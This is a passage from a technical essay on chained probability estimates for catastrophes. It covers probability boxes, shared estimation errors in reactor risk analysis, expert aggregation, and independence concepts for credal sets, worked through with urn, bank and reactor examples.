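| 0.5–0.7 | 0.3–0.5 | 25% | 0.15–0.35 |
| 0.5–0.7 | 0.5–0.7 | 25% | 0.25–0.49 |

Only the last combination can give a product above 0.35, so the chance of a product that high is between 0 and 25%. The four lower ends average 0.16 and the four upper ends average 0.36, so the mean of the product lies between them. That range is narrower than the 0.09 to 0.49 she gets by multiplying the ends of the ranges, whereas uniform distributions give a single figure of 0.25. If she does not want to assume that the errors are unrelated, she can allow any pairing of the halves. The chance of a product above 0.35 could then be as high as 50%, and the mean lies between 0.15 and 0.37.

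With six steps and unrelated errors, the mean of the product is between 0.41% and 4.7%, and the chance that the product exceeds 5% is at most 34%. With uniform distributions, that chance was about 1%. Each step had a median of 0.5 in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the uniform shape.

A box can also combine a range for one quantity with a distribution for another. Ferson multiplies a quantity known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.3 by one with a lognormal distribution whose median is 5. Replacing the range with a uniform distribution gives about a 15% chance that the product is below 1. The true chance could be as high as 50%, if the first quantity is exactly 0.2.

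A probability box can include distributions that do not fit the facts used to build it, as Ferson and colleagues warn, so it can cover cases that the analyst has ruled out. Its bounds still contain the true distribution if the inputs are right. But if the analyst is wrong about a median, the box will be wrong too, and for a step with no track record the median may be as much of a guess as the shape of the distribution.

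### Which method suits which chain

Distributions work best for steps that rest on counting. If 12 of 24 comparable crises went on to the next stage, and the analyst started by treating every frequency as equally likely, her distribution is bell-shaped and centred on 0.5, with 95% of its probability between about 0.31 and 0.69. The data largely determine that shape, so she does not have to choose it. Distributions are also safe when every range is narrow. If the top of each range is less than 1.5 times the bottom, switching between uniform and log-uniform shapes changes the mean of a six-step product by less than 9%. She also needs a distribution, or at least a mean, to get a single probability for a bet or an expected loss.

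Strict ranges suit steps for which an analyst can rule out extreme values but has no reason to prefer one remaining value to another, especially if one mistaken belief could affect several steps. They also suit an estimate that people with different views will use, because nobody has to accept the analyst's choice of distribution. But they become uninformative in long chains. Multiplying twelve steps that each range from 0.3 to 0.7 gives a result between 0.00005% and 1.4%. If that range is too wide to be useful, the analyst has to find more evidence or use fewer steps.

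A probability box suits estimates whose steps differ in kind, for example when the first comes from historical data and the rest from judgement. It is worth the extra work mainly when the analyst has evidence for a mean or a median, such as the record of forecasters whose past probabilities proved accurate.

If she cannot decide, she can calculate the product by more than one method. Suppose a safeguard is worth buying whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 0.05%. In the running example, even the lower end of the strict range is above that, so the shape of the distributions doesn't affect the decision. If the threshold is 5%, the strict range includes values on both sides of it, and the 1% chance of exceeding it comes from her assumptions. She should then state and justify those assumptions, because a reader who rejects them has no reason to accept the 1%.

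## When estimates of different steps share the same error

The 1% chance that the running example exceeds 5% depends on the assumption that the analyst's errors on different steps are unrelated. That assumption is often false when one person judges all six steps using the same beliefs about how the world works.

### Dependent events and dependent estimates

Suppose a ship has two pumps in the same engine room. A flood that stops the first will probably stop the second, so the second is more likely to fail if the first does. This is event dependence, and the usual way to handle it is to make the second pump's failure probability conditional on the first pump's failure.

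Now suppose that the pumps are at opposite ends of the ship and neither can affect the other, but the engineer took both failure rates from the same manufacturer's tests. If the tests were too gentle, both rates are too low. This is estimate dependence, in which an error in one estimate makes a similar error in the other more likely.

Conditioning each step's probability on the earlier steps does not account for dependence between the estimates, because it does not specify which values in one step's range go with which values in another's. Suppose steps three and four both have the range 0.3 to 0.7, and the true value for step three is near 0.7. The analyst still has to decide whether that makes a high value for step four more likely.

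### One unknown value behind all six steps

The link is strongest when a single unknown quantity determines every step. Suppose that each step of the running example is a failure by the same institution to notice a problem, and the analyst thinks the institution is equally likely to fail each time. She doesn't know how likely, and treats every value between 0.3 and 0.7 as equally plausible. If the shared value is p, the probability of the catastrophe is p⁶, and its mean is

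(0.7⁷ − 0.3⁷) / (7 × 0.4) = 2.9%.

With unrelated errors, the mean was 1.6% and the middle 90% of the distribution ran from 0.5% to 3.5%. When the steps share the same error, the middle 90% runs from 0.32⁶ to 0.68⁶, or about 0.1% to 9.9%, and the chance that the product exceeds 5% rises from about 1% to 23%.

The mean rises because a high shared value adds more to the product than an equally low one takes away. With all six steps at 0.5, the product is 1.6%. Raising them all to 0.7 adds about 10 percentage points, while lowering them all to 0.3 subtracts 1.5.

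Usually some steps rest on one belief and some on another. The table shows the mean when different groups of steps share a value.

| Steps that share a value | Mean of the product |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| Three pairs | 1.8% |
| Two groups of three | 2.1% |
| All six | 2.9% |

These differences are modest because the ranges are fairly narrow. If each step's probability were distributed log-uniformly between 0.001 and 1, the mean overall probability would be 0.0009% with unrelated errors and 2.4% if all steps shared one value, about 2,600 times as high.

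The analyst could also reach 2.9% with single numbers, by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. Her estimates would be 0.50, 0.53, 0.55, 0.57, 0.59 and 0.60, rising because each failure suggests that the institution is worse than she thought. The example of the fragile or robust political system required the same adjustment. Someone who gives all six steps a mean of 0.5 and multiplies the means has not made this adjustment, even if she carefully worded each step as conditional on the earlier ones.

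Strict ranges need no such adjustment. All six values could be 0.3, or all six could be 0.7, so multiplying the ends of the ranges gives 0.073% to 11.8% whether or not the steps share a value. An analyst who suspects that her errors run in the same direction, but doesn't know how closely they are related, is therefore safer using ranges than a simulation that treats the errors as unrelated.

### How reactor engineers handle shared errors

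Nuclear engineers call this problem the state-of-knowledge correlation. Apostolakis and Kaplan described it in 1981, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's current guidance tells reactor operators how to handle it. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains that a plant may have many pumps of one type, and that engineers usually estimate the failure rate of each from the same pooled records. Any error in that estimate therefore applies to all the pumps.

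Engineers can easily account for shared errors in a simulation by first identifying the components whose failure rates come from the same data. In each run, the program then draws one failure rate and uses it for every component in that group. If it drew a separate rate for each pump, a high rate for one would often offset a low rate for another, even though all the pumps have the same unknown failure rate.

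Drouin and colleagues illustrate the effect with two valves, where the system fails only if neither opens. If X is the unknown failure probability that both valves share, the probability that both fail is X², and

mean of X² = (mean of X)² + variance of X.

Multiplying the two means leaves out the variance. In their example the mean of X is 0.0015, and multiplying it by itself gives 2.3 in a million, but the correct mean is 6 in a million, about 2.7 times as high. Ignoring the correlation also makes the variance of the result about 50 times too small.

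The error from ignoring the correlation grows quickly with the uncertainty about the shared probability. Engineers often give a failure probability a lognormal distribution and describe its spread by an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. With a median of 1 in 1,000 and an error factor of 10, the mean is about 2.7 in 1,000. Multiplying two such means gives 7 in a million, but if both components share the same probability, the correct mean probability that both fail is 50 in a million, about seven times higher. In general, multiplying the means understates the risk by a factor of e^(σ²) for two components, where σ is the natural logarithm of the error factor, divided by 1.645. For three components, it understates the risk by the cube of that factor.

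| Error factor | Understatement, two components | Understatement, three components |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 times | 3.8 times |
| 5 | 2.6 times | 18 times |
| 10 | 7.1 times | 357 times |

An understated mean can also remove a risk from the analysis. A reactor model contains an enormous number of combinations of failures, so engineers commonly discard those below a cut-off, such as one in a billion per year. A combination estimated to be just below the cut-off may be above it once they allow for the shared error.

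Reactor engineers treat the state-of-knowledge correlation separately from common-cause failures, a form of event dependence in which one event disables several components at once. Drouin and colleagues warn that allowing for one does not allow for the other. The two can also involve different groups of components. All the pumps in one cooling system might fail from a common cause, while the pooled records used to estimate their failure rate might cover every pump of that type in the plant.

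The correlation's effect varies from plant to plant and shrinks as engineers collect separate data for different components. Drouin and colleagues note that including the correlation is often easier than working out whether it matters. In companion guidance, EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, also favors including it. Analysts of catastrophes have more reason to include it, because they seldom have separate data for any step.

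Shared errors matter even when an analyst adds probabilities instead of multiplying them, as she does for separate routes to a catastrophe. They don't change the mean of the total, but if she is too optimistic about every route, she will understate the total by more than if her errors partly cancelled. Treating the errors as unrelated therefore makes the spread too narrow.

### When errors offset each other

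Dependence between estimates can also make a chained estimate more certain than its steps. Suppose a historian studying a disputed border is unsure what to count as a crisis. Over the past 100 years she finds 10 serious crises, or 40 if she includes minor incidents, with never more than one in a year. Four led to fighting under either definition. She therefore estimates a 10% chance of a crisis in a given year and a 40% chance that a crisis leads to fighting, or 40% and 10% if she includes minor incidents. Either way, the chance of fighting in a year is 4%. A reader who saw only that each estimate ranged from 10% to 40% would multiply the ends of the ranges and get 1% to 16%.

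The same thing happens when two safeguards compete for resources. Suppose a museum divides a fixed security budget between its front door and its vault. A burglar gets through the door with probability p and then into the vault with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0.3 and 0.7. Both steps have the range 0.3 to 0.7, and multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives 0.09 to 0.49. But the burglar's chance of success is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 0.3 or 0.7 and peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. It can't reach 0.09 or 0.49 because the fixed budget keeps the two barriers from both being strong or both being weak.

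If the six steps of the running example formed three such pairs, the range would shrink from 0.073–11.8% to 0.93–1.6%. An analyst who knows of a trade-off like this should therefore calculate the product directly from the quantity the steps share.

### Two experts who agree on the total

Experts who give a higher probability for one step often give a lower one for another, so their differences offset each other when the steps are multiplied. Suppose two economists estimate the chance that depositors rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and the chance that the bank then fails. The first thinks that rumours cause most bank runs and that sound banks survive them, so she gives 0.9 and 0.1. The second thinks that depositors panic only when a bank is already in serious trouble, so he gives 0.1 and 0.9. Both put the chance of a run followed by failure at 9%.

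Two economists each estimate a total probability of 9%, one by multiplying 0.1 by 0.9 and the other by multiplying 0.9 by 0.1. An analyst who records only the range for each step gets 0.1 to 0.9 for both, and multiplying these ranges gives a total between 1% and 81%. If she instead averages the two estimates for each step and multiplies the averages, she gets 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, nearly three times the economists' figure. Averaging their totals gives 9%, whatever the weights.

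The 81% combines the first economist's probability of a run with the second's probability of failure after a run. But her 0.9 is for runs caused by rumours, and his is for the serious runs he expects. If he came to believe that rumours often start runs, he would presumably lower his estimate of how often a run brings down a bank. So neither economist believes the 81% figure, and neither would adopt it after being persuaded by the other on one step.

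### Rectangular sets

An analyst who multiplies the economists' stepwise ranges is using a rectangular credal set, which contains every combination of the admissible step probabilities. Epstein and Schneider (2002) point out in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* that any credal set has a smallest rectangular set that contains it. For a chain, the analyst finds it by collecting the admissible values for each step and allowing every combination. Enlarging the set this way leaves the range for each step unchanged but can widen the range for the total.

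Epstein and Schneider show the error this can cause with a version of Ellsberg's urn. It has 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, and the decision maker believes that between 15 and 45 are blue. Someone draws a ball and first reveals whether it is green. The probability of drawing red is then the product of two steps. The probability that the ball is not green is between 0.5 and 0.83, and the probability that it is red given that it is not green is between 0.4 and 0.67. Multiplying the two lower ends and the two upper ends gives a range of 0.2 to 0.56, although the decision maker knows that the probability of red is exactly one third. More blue balls make the first step more likely and the second less likely, and the rectangular set leaves out that link.

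Enlarging the set can also reverse a decision. A bet on "blue or green" wins with a known probability of 2/3, while a bet on "red or green" could win with a probability as low as 1/2. Someone who follows maxmin expected utility therefore prefers the first. In the rectangular set, the lowest probability of "blue or green" falls to 4/9 and that of "red or green" stays at 1/2, so she now prefers the second.

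Whether a set is rectangular depends on the order in which information arrives. If the analyst first learned whether the ball was red, the first step would have a probability of exactly one third, and the original set would already be rectangular. So an analyst who knows the probability of a combination of events better than the probabilities of its parts should treat that combination as a single step.

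Epstein and Schneider nevertheless favour rectangular sets in many settings because they make later choices agree with earlier plans (dynamic consistency). In one of their examples, a number rises or falls by 1 at each moment, and the chance of a rise can lie anywhere in a fixed range, whatever has happened before. With a range of 0.3 to 0.7, six rises in a row match the running example. If the analyst forms her beliefs one step at a time, as in this case, allowing every combination describes them correctly.

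They also distinguish the probability distributions that someone thinks possible from the set she uses to make decisions, which may be larger. An analyst might plan with a rectangular set, but a reader who asks what the probability of catastrophe could be wants to know which distributions she thinks possible.

### Whole chains or recombined steps

Some decision theorists recommend recombining experts' opinions. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, add "new" experts to a group until the set is rectangular, which they present as a way to avoid sure regret. Ceron and Vergopoulos, in *Objective rationality and recursive multiple priors*, similarly describe a decision maker who starts from a set of objectively justified probabilities and judges each option by its worst expected value over the smallest rectangular set containing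 them.

With the two economists, the added experts would include one who gives 0.9 to both steps. If the bank's failure would cost 100 units, someone using the rectangular set would pay up to 81 units to prevent it, while someone who kept each economist's estimates together would pay up to 9. That is a large difference to accept for the sake of consistency, given that the 81% comes from an expert the procedure invented.

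Recombining is easier to justify when the experts know different things. Suppose the first economist has spent her career studying depositors and the second has spent his studying insolvent banks. Each is probably more reliable on their own step, so an estimate that takes 0.9 from each might be better than either economist's own. Their agreement on 9% is also weak evidence for that figure, because each thinks the other is badly wrong about both steps. If each is right about a different step, the true probability is 1% or 81%.

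The analyst can often settle this by asking each expert whether accepting the other's figure for the first step would change their own figure for the second. If not, recombining the steps is reasonable. If so, the expert's figures depend on each other, and she should keep the chain whole or ask for a new second figure. When she cannot ask, she can report both results, 9% from whole chains and 1% to 81% from recombined steps, and explain why they differ.

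### Two forecasters who disagree on every step

Suppose one forecaster gives each of six steps a 10% chance, and another gives each step 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%. Mixing one forecaster's estimates for some steps with the other's for the rest does not change the range from the lowest total to the highest, because one forecaster is lower on every step. But it greatly changes any single figure the analyst derives from the two.

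The average of their totals is 47%. If she instead picks one of the two forecasters at random for each step, the average total is 0.545⁶, or 2.6%. Of the 64 equally likely combinations, 57 give a total below 1%, because they include at least two steps at 10%.

The analyst could also take the geometric mean of the two forecasters' odds, which is the square root of their product. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. For the two totals, this method gives a probability of 0.4%. The table compares both methods, applied to the totals and to each step before multiplying.

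| Method | Applied to the totals | Applied to each step, then multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 47% | 2.6% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.4% | 21% |

An advantage of the geometric mean is that if both forecasters learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too, which is not generally true of the average. But it is a poor guide to betting when one forecaster is right and the other is wrong. If each is equally likely to be right, a ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens is worth 47 cents, so someone who trusted the 0.4% and sold it for 1 cent would lose 46 cents on average.

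Whether to use 47% or 2.6% depends on why the forecasters disagree. The 47% applies if one of them is right about every step, for example because their disagreement comes down to whether institutions usually correct their mistakes. The 2.6% applies if each step is a separate dispute, so that being right about one doesn't make a forecaster more likely to be right about the next. The same choice affected the headline figure of a survey on loss of control over AI.

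In this example, the pattern of answers favours the first explanation. If the six disputes were unrelated, and each forecaster were equally likely to give the higher figure on any step, the chance of the same person being higher on all six would be only 1 in 32. The first explanation can dominate the result even if the analyst is unsure of it. If she gives it a 50% chance, the overall probability is about 25%. If she gives it a 10% chance, the overall probability is still 7%, nearly three times the figure from mixing the steps.

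## Choosing an independence assumption for sets of probabilities

An analyst who has allowed for shared errors in her estimates still has to decide how the events themselves are related. Independence has one standard definition for a single probability distribution but several for a credal set, and the one she chooses can change the range for the result.

### Why one idea splits into several

Under a single distribution, two events are independent if learning about one would not change the probability of the other. If neither event has probability zero, this is true exactly when the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities.

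The two descriptions are not equivalent when the probability of an event B is a range, say 0.4 to 0.5. The credal set may include a distribution under which B has a probability of 0.4 if A happens and 0.5 if it doesn't, and another with the reverse pattern. A and B are dependent under both distributions, but learning whether A happens leaves the analyst's range for B at 0.4 to 0.5.

An analyst could require A and B to be independent under every distribution in the set. That conflicts with the common requirement that credal sets be convex, meaning that they contain every weighted average of their members. For example, suppose two experts both treat two steps as independent, but one gives each step a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging their distributions makes the steps dependent. De Campos and Moral (1995), in *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities*,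 prove that if two variables are independent under every distribution in a convex set, at least one of them must have a single precise distribution. An analyst who has ranges for both steps therefore needs another definition of independence.

Couso, Moral and Walley (1999), in *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities*, compare six definitions of independence using two urns of ten balls each. The first urn holds 5 red balls, 2 white ones and 3 that could be either colour, so the probability of drawing red is between 0.5 and 0.8. The second holds 3 red, 3 white and 4 that could be either, so the probability is between 0.3 and 0.7. Someone draws one ball from each urn, and Couso and colleagues ask how likely the two balls are to have the same colour.

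### Unknown interaction and the Fréchet bounds

Under the weakest assumption, unknown interaction, the analyst knows nothing about how the two draws relate. For example, someone might number the balls in each urn from 1 to 10, pick one number at random, and take the ball with that number from both urns. Suppose each urn has five red balls. The colours always match if the red balls have the same numbers in both urns, and never match if they have no numbers in common. The probability of a match could therefore be anything from 0 to 1.

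The probability that several events all happen has tighter limits, called the Fréchet bounds after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. If the events have probabilities p_1 to p_n, then

max(0, p_1 + … + p_n − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n happen) ≤ min(p_1, …, p_n).

The upper bound holds because the chance that all the events happen cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one. For the lower bound, the chance that at least one event does not happen is at most the sum of each event's chance of not happening, which is n minus the sum of the probabilities. Subtracting this from 1 gives the bound. When the probabilities are given as ranges, the analyst uses the low ends in the lower bound and the high ends in the upper bound.

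Suppose one team of plant scientists puts the probability that a new wheat disease reaches a region within ten years at 0.8 to 0.9. Another team gives the same range for the probability that farmers there will have no resistant variety by then. Neither team considered the other's event. If the two events were independent, the probability of both would be between 0.8 × 0.8 and 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.64 to 0.81. But the approach of the disease might prompt breeders to work faster, or the same cuts to research might both let the disease in and delay the resistant variety. The Fréchet bounds allow for both possibilities and give 0.6 to 0.9. The low end is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1, which is the probability of both events if each has probability 0.8 and at least one is certain to happen.

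A risk analyst needs these bounds whenever she has only unconditional probabilities and doesn't know how the events are related. This happens when separate teams estimate separate steps, as in the wheat example. It also happens when she takes a step's frequency from all past cases instead of only those in which the earlier steps had occurred. Surveys create the same problem when they ask for the probability of each event by some date without telling respondents to assume that the other events occur.

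Without an assumption about how the events depend on each other, the bounds are very wide when the events are only moderately likely. If the six ranges of 0.3 to 0.7 in the running example were unconditional, the probability of the catastrophe would be between 0 and 70%, instead of 0.073% to 11.8%. The lower bound is above zero only if the low ends of the six ranges average more than 5/6. If six events each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all of them happen is between 40% and 90%, compared with 53% if they are independent.

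Partial knowledge of how the steps are related can narrow the result. If the analyst is confident that the earlier steps never make a later one less likely, the product of the low ends is a valid lower bound again, and the range for the running example becomes 0.073% to 70%. She may also have conditional ranges within groups of steps but not between them. For example, if one team estimates steps one to three as a chain, and another estimates steps four to six as a chain without assuming that the first three happen, each chain has a range of 2.7% to 34.3%. The probability that all six steps happen is then between 0 and 34.3%.

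### Epistemic irrelevance and epistemic independence

In another version of the urn example, the second ball comes from the second urn if the first ball is red and from a third urn if it is white. The third urn, like the second, has 3 red balls, 3 white balls and 4 that could be either colour. The probability that the second ball is red is between 0.3 and 0.7 in both cases, so seeing the first ball does not change this range. Couso and colleagues call the first draw epistemically irrelevant to the second.

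The draws may still be dependent, because the second and third urns may have different contents. A match is most likely when the first urn has 8 red balls, the second has 7 red and the third has 7 white. The probability of a match is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.7. The lowest possible probability is 0.3.

Epistemic irrelevance can hold in only one direction. If the second urn is mostly red and the third mostly white, a red second ball is evidence that the first ball was red. Epistemic independence requires irrelevance in both directions. The probability that the second ball is red must be between 0.3 and 0.7 whatever the colour of the first, and the probability that the first is red must be between 0.5 and 0.8 whatever the colour of the second. This excludes some of the distributions that one-way irrelevance allows and narrows the range for a match to between 0.32 and 0.68.

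### Strong independence

Now suppose that the draws don't influence each other and that the contents of one urn give no information about the contents of the other. The analyst is still unsure how many red balls each urn has, but for any combination of contents, the two draws are independent in the ordinary sense. This assumption is called strong independence. Its credal set consists of the products of any admissible distribution for the first urn and any admissible distribution for the second, together with the weighted averages of those products. The probability of a match is now between 0.38 and 0.62.

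The table compares the probability of a match with the probability that both balls are red. Random set independence falls between unknown interaction and epistemic irrelevance.

| Assumption | Both red | Same colour |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown interaction | 0–0.70 | 0–1 |
| Random set independence | 0.15–0.56 | 0.21–0.79 |
| Epistemic irrelevance | 0.15–0.56 | 0.30–0.70 |
| Epistemic independence | 0.15–0.56 | 0.32–0.68 |
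| Strong independence | 0.15–0.56 | 0.38–0.62 |

Random set independence describes a case in which the balls of unknown colour start out unpainted. Someone draws the two balls independently, then paints any unpainted ones by an unknown method that may depend on both balls.

Two further definitions apply when the analyst knows something that links the urns. One is independence in the selection, which requires the draws to be independent once the contents of both urns are fixed, but allows the contents of one urn to be related to those of the other. If the analyst knows that all seven balls of unknown colour have the same colour, the probability of drawing white from the first urn and red from the second is between 0.14 and 0.15, compared with 0.06 to 0.35 under strong independence. The museum's door and vault were linked in the same way, because they shared a fixed budget. The name can mislead,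 because the draws can satisfy this definition even when one reveals the other. If the analyst knew only that the 20 balls were all red or all white, the draws would still satisfy independence in the selection, but seeing one ball would reveal the colour of the other.

The last definition, repetition independence, covers two urns with the same unknown contents. It matches the version of the running example in which one unknown value determined all six steps.

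### Why the products survive

The range for "both red" is 0.15 to 0.56 under every assumption in the table except unknown interaction. The lower limit is the product of the two low ends, and the upper limit is the product of the two high ends. The probability of two red balls is the probability that the first is red times the probability that the second is red given that the first is. Under epistemic irrelevance, the second factor still ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, so the result cannot fall outside these limits. It can reach them because the set contains the distributions in which the draws are independent and both urns are at their low ends, or both at their high ends.

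De Cooman, Miranda and Zaffalon, in *Independent Natural Extension*, extend this to any finite number of variables. They start with a credal set for each variable and assume that learning about some variables would not change the analyst's beliefs about the rest. They prove that there is always a largest joint credal set that fits these inputs, which they call the independent natural extension. They also prove that it factorises, so the lower probability that all the events happen is the product of their lower probabilities, and likewise for the upper probabilities. Strong independence gives a smaller set but the same lower and upper probabilities that all the events happen.

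Factorisation also applies to quantities. Suppose a factory expects to sell between 100 and 300 machines and to make between −2 and 5 units of profit on each, and the two quantities are independent in either sense. The lowest expected total profit is 300 × (−2) = −600, because selling more machines increases a loss. If the profit per machine could not be negative, the lowest expected total would be the product of the two lower bounds. *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (De Bock, 2018) shows that factorisation can also hold for variables with infinitely many possible values, if the theory uses a suitable consistency condition.

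A chained estimate needs an even weaker assumption than epistemic irrelevance, because its second range already assumes that the first step has happened. The probability of the second step if the first fails does not affect the probability that both happen.

### Where epistemic and strong independence differ

The two assumptions can disagree about the probability that two events either both happen or both fail to happen. Suppose that A and B each have a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. Under strong independence, the analyst calculates ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) for each admissible a and b. This can be rewritten as

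0.5 + 2 × (0.5 − a) × (0.5 − b).

Neither bracket can be negative, so the lowest value is 0.5, which occurs when either probability is 0.5. The highest is 0.52, when both are 0.4.

Epistemic independence allows more distributions. Let w be the probability of both events, x of A alone, y of B alone and z of neither. If A happens, B must still have a probability of at least 0.4, so x is at most 1.5w. If B does not happen, A must have a probability of at most 0.5, so x is at most z. Reversing the roles of A and B gives the same limits for y. Therefore x + y is at most 3w and also at most 2z. Taking 40% of the first limit and 60% of the second gives

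x + y ≤ 1.2w + 1.2z.

The four probabilities add up to 1, so 2.2 × (w + z) must be at least 1, and the lowest possible value of w + z is 1/2.2, or 5/11. It reaches this value when w = 2/11 and x = y = z = 3/11. B then has a probability of 0.4 if A happens and 0.5 if it doesn't, so each event makes the other slightly less likely, but both probabilities stay within their ranges.

Cozman's *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* lists the six extreme distributions for this case. The highest probability they give for "both or neither" is 5/9, so the full range is 0.455 to 0.556 under epistemic independence, compared with 0.5 to 0.52 under strong independence. The epistemic range is about five times as wide, although the range for each event is the same under both assumptions.

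The two assumptions give the same upper and lower ends for any outcome that each event can only make more likely, such as "all six steps happen", "at least one of four routes leads to catastrophe" or "at least two of three pumps fail". The analyst gets the upper end by giving every event its highest probability, regardless of what has happened before, and the lower end by giving every event its lowest. The events are independent in both of the resulting distributions.

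"Both or neither" is different because B makes this outcome more likely if A happens and less likely if A doesn't. Risk questions have this form when the danger comes from exactly one of two events happening. For example, two rival states may each acquire a new missile defence, and an analyst may think war is likeliest if only one of them does. If each state's probability of acquiring it ranges from 0.4 to 0.5, the chance that exactly one does is 48% to 50% under strong independence and 44% to 55% under epistemic independence. The same problem can arise when one route to a catastrophe requires a government to intervene in a conflict and another requires it to stay out.

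### When averaging the distributions matters

Strong independence deals with the convexity problem by requiring the events to be independent only under the extreme distributions of the set. Weighted averages of these distributions stay in the set, including those under which the events are dependent. Keeping these averages doesn't affect lower and upper probabilities or maxmin expected utility, because an average can't lie outside the range of the values it combines.

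It can affect a choice between three or more acts. Cozman repeats an example from Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli in which one distribution gives three possible states probabilities of 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8, and another gives them 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The acts have these payoffs.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Act 3 has the highest expected payoff under the first distribution and act 1 under the second. Under an equal mixture of the two distributions, act 2 is best, with an expected payoff of 3.25 compared with 3.125 for each of the others. Levi's rule of E-admissibility permits any act that is best under at least one distribution in the set, so adding such mixtures to it makes act 2 permissible.

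If the two distributions came from experts who agree that certain steps are independent, the average that supports act 2 may represent a view that both experts reject. An analyst who uses Levi's rule with several options should then leave out the averages and require independence under every remaining distribution, a condition Cozman calls strict independence. Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues have developed axioms for choice that justify using sets without the averages. Someone who only wants the range of a catastrophe's probability can ignore the issue.

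### What credal networks assume

A credal network is a diagram in which arrows point to each variable from the variables that directly influence it. Each variable has a credal set for every combination of values those influences can take. Once the values of its direct influences are known, a variable is independent of all other earlier variables. The simplest credal network is a chain, with one arrow from each variable to the next.

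Most credal networks use strong independence, according to *Epistemic Irrelevance in Credal Nets* (de Cooman, Hermans and colleagues, 2010). Such a network is equivalent to a set of ordinary Bayesian networks with the same graph but different probabilities. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (2025) also uses strong independence, but describes it as a practical choice and notes that there is no single way to combine the separate credal sets.

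De Cooman, Hermans and colleagues replace strong independence with epistemic irrelevance in tree-shaped networks. They report that this does not change predictions that follow the arrows, from earlier variables to later ones. It can change the results when the analyst reasons backwards from a later observation. A practical advantage of strong independence is that it preserves the usual rules for deriving further independences from a diagram, while epistemic independence breaks one of them.

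In *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025) study credal chains. They convert each range into a belief function, which assigns some probability to "either outcome" without dividing it between the two, and compare the results with the exact ranges, which are easy to compute for a chain. Suppose A has a range of 0.3 to 0.7, and B has that range whether or not A happens. The exact range for B is 0.3 to 0.7, but their formula gives 0.22 to 0.78. They conclude that the belief-function ranges are often too wide to be practical.

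*A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) extends conditional independence to events with incomplete descriptions, such as a "crisis" whose definition leaves some incidents borderline. Even a single distribution gives such an event a range of probabilities, because the borderline incidents may or may not count. The theory combines this uncertainty with that of a credal set.

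An analyst who models a catastrophe as a credal chain should check the diagram's arrows before choosing a type of independence. A chain with arrows only between neighbouring steps assumes that, given step three, steps one and two provide no further information about step four. This assumption failed in the example of a political system that could be fragile or robust, because each earlier step was further evidence of fragility. The analyst can either add arrows to each step from all the earlier ones, or state each step's range on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened.

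### Which assumption to make

The definitions differ partly because they are based on different interpretations of what a range means. De Cooman, Miranda and Zaffalon argue that strong independence assumes there is a true precise distribution that the analyst has not fully identified. An expert can say that news about one event would not change her view of another without claiming that such a distribution exists. Treating her statement as strong independence may therefore produce a narrower range than she would accept.

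Couso, Moral and Walley agree that strong independence usually suits separate random processes, such as draws from unconnected urns. They disagree about cases with no such process. Walley prefers the epistemic concepts for these cases because they have a simple betting interpretation. Couso and Moral think strong independence still applies if the events have no causal connection, though all three accept that this use of it can't be justified in terms of betting.

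Cozman develops a result from work by Serafín Moral and Andrés Cano that can be used to test an independence assumption. Suppose an analyst treats A and B as epistemically independent, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and then learns that the probability of B is exactly 4/9. If she only discards the distributions that disagree, one of those left gives B a probability of 0.4 if A does not happen. The probability of B can now depend on whether A happens, so the two are no longer epistemically independent. Strong independence would still hold after any such update. Cozman acknowledges that the analyst could instead restate her judgement of independence after learning the new figure, so the test shows what she is committed to only if she updates by discarding distributions.

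An analyst estimating the probability of a catastrophe should first check what her ranges are conditional on. If each range assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, she can get the range for every step happening by multiplying the lower ends together and the upper ends together, with no independence assumption. If the ranges are unconditional, she should use the Fréchet bounds unless she can defend a claim about how the events relate. If she can defend the claim that learning about some events would not change her ranges for the others, she can multiply the ends as before, and epistemic and strong independence give the same result.

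An analyst has to choose between strong and epistemic independence only when an event could make the outcome more likely in some circumstances and less likely in others. Strong independence is reasonable if the events come from separate processes, each with a definite but unknown chance, and she would still call them independent after learning either chance exactly. Otherwise she should use the epistemic range, which is at least as wide as the range under strong independence.

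## Updating the chain after learning about one stage

An analyst's estimate may become outdated after she chooses her ranges. A step may happen or fail, or she may see evidence that makes a step more or less likely.

### When a step happens or fails

If the first step of the running example happens, its probability becomes 1 and drops out of the product. The other five ranges stay the same, because each already assumed that the first step had happened. The range for the catastrophe rises from 0.073–11.8% to 0.24–16.8%. If the first step does not happen, the probability of catastrophe by this route falls to zero, leaving only the probability of other routes.

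Both ends of the range rise after the step happens because the catastrophe is now more likely, and the range becomes about 5 percentage points wider. The extra width does not mean the analyst knows less about the catastrophe. If the step had failed, the range would have shrunk to a single value.

Learning about one stage can also turn an exact figure into a wide range. The two economists from the bank example agreed on 9% for a run followed by failure, although one put the chance of a run at 90% and the other at 10%. If a run starts, the first economist's probability of failure is 10% and the second's is 90%. The run settles their disagreement about the first step, which had offset their disagreement about the second. If no run starts, both give this route a probability of zero.

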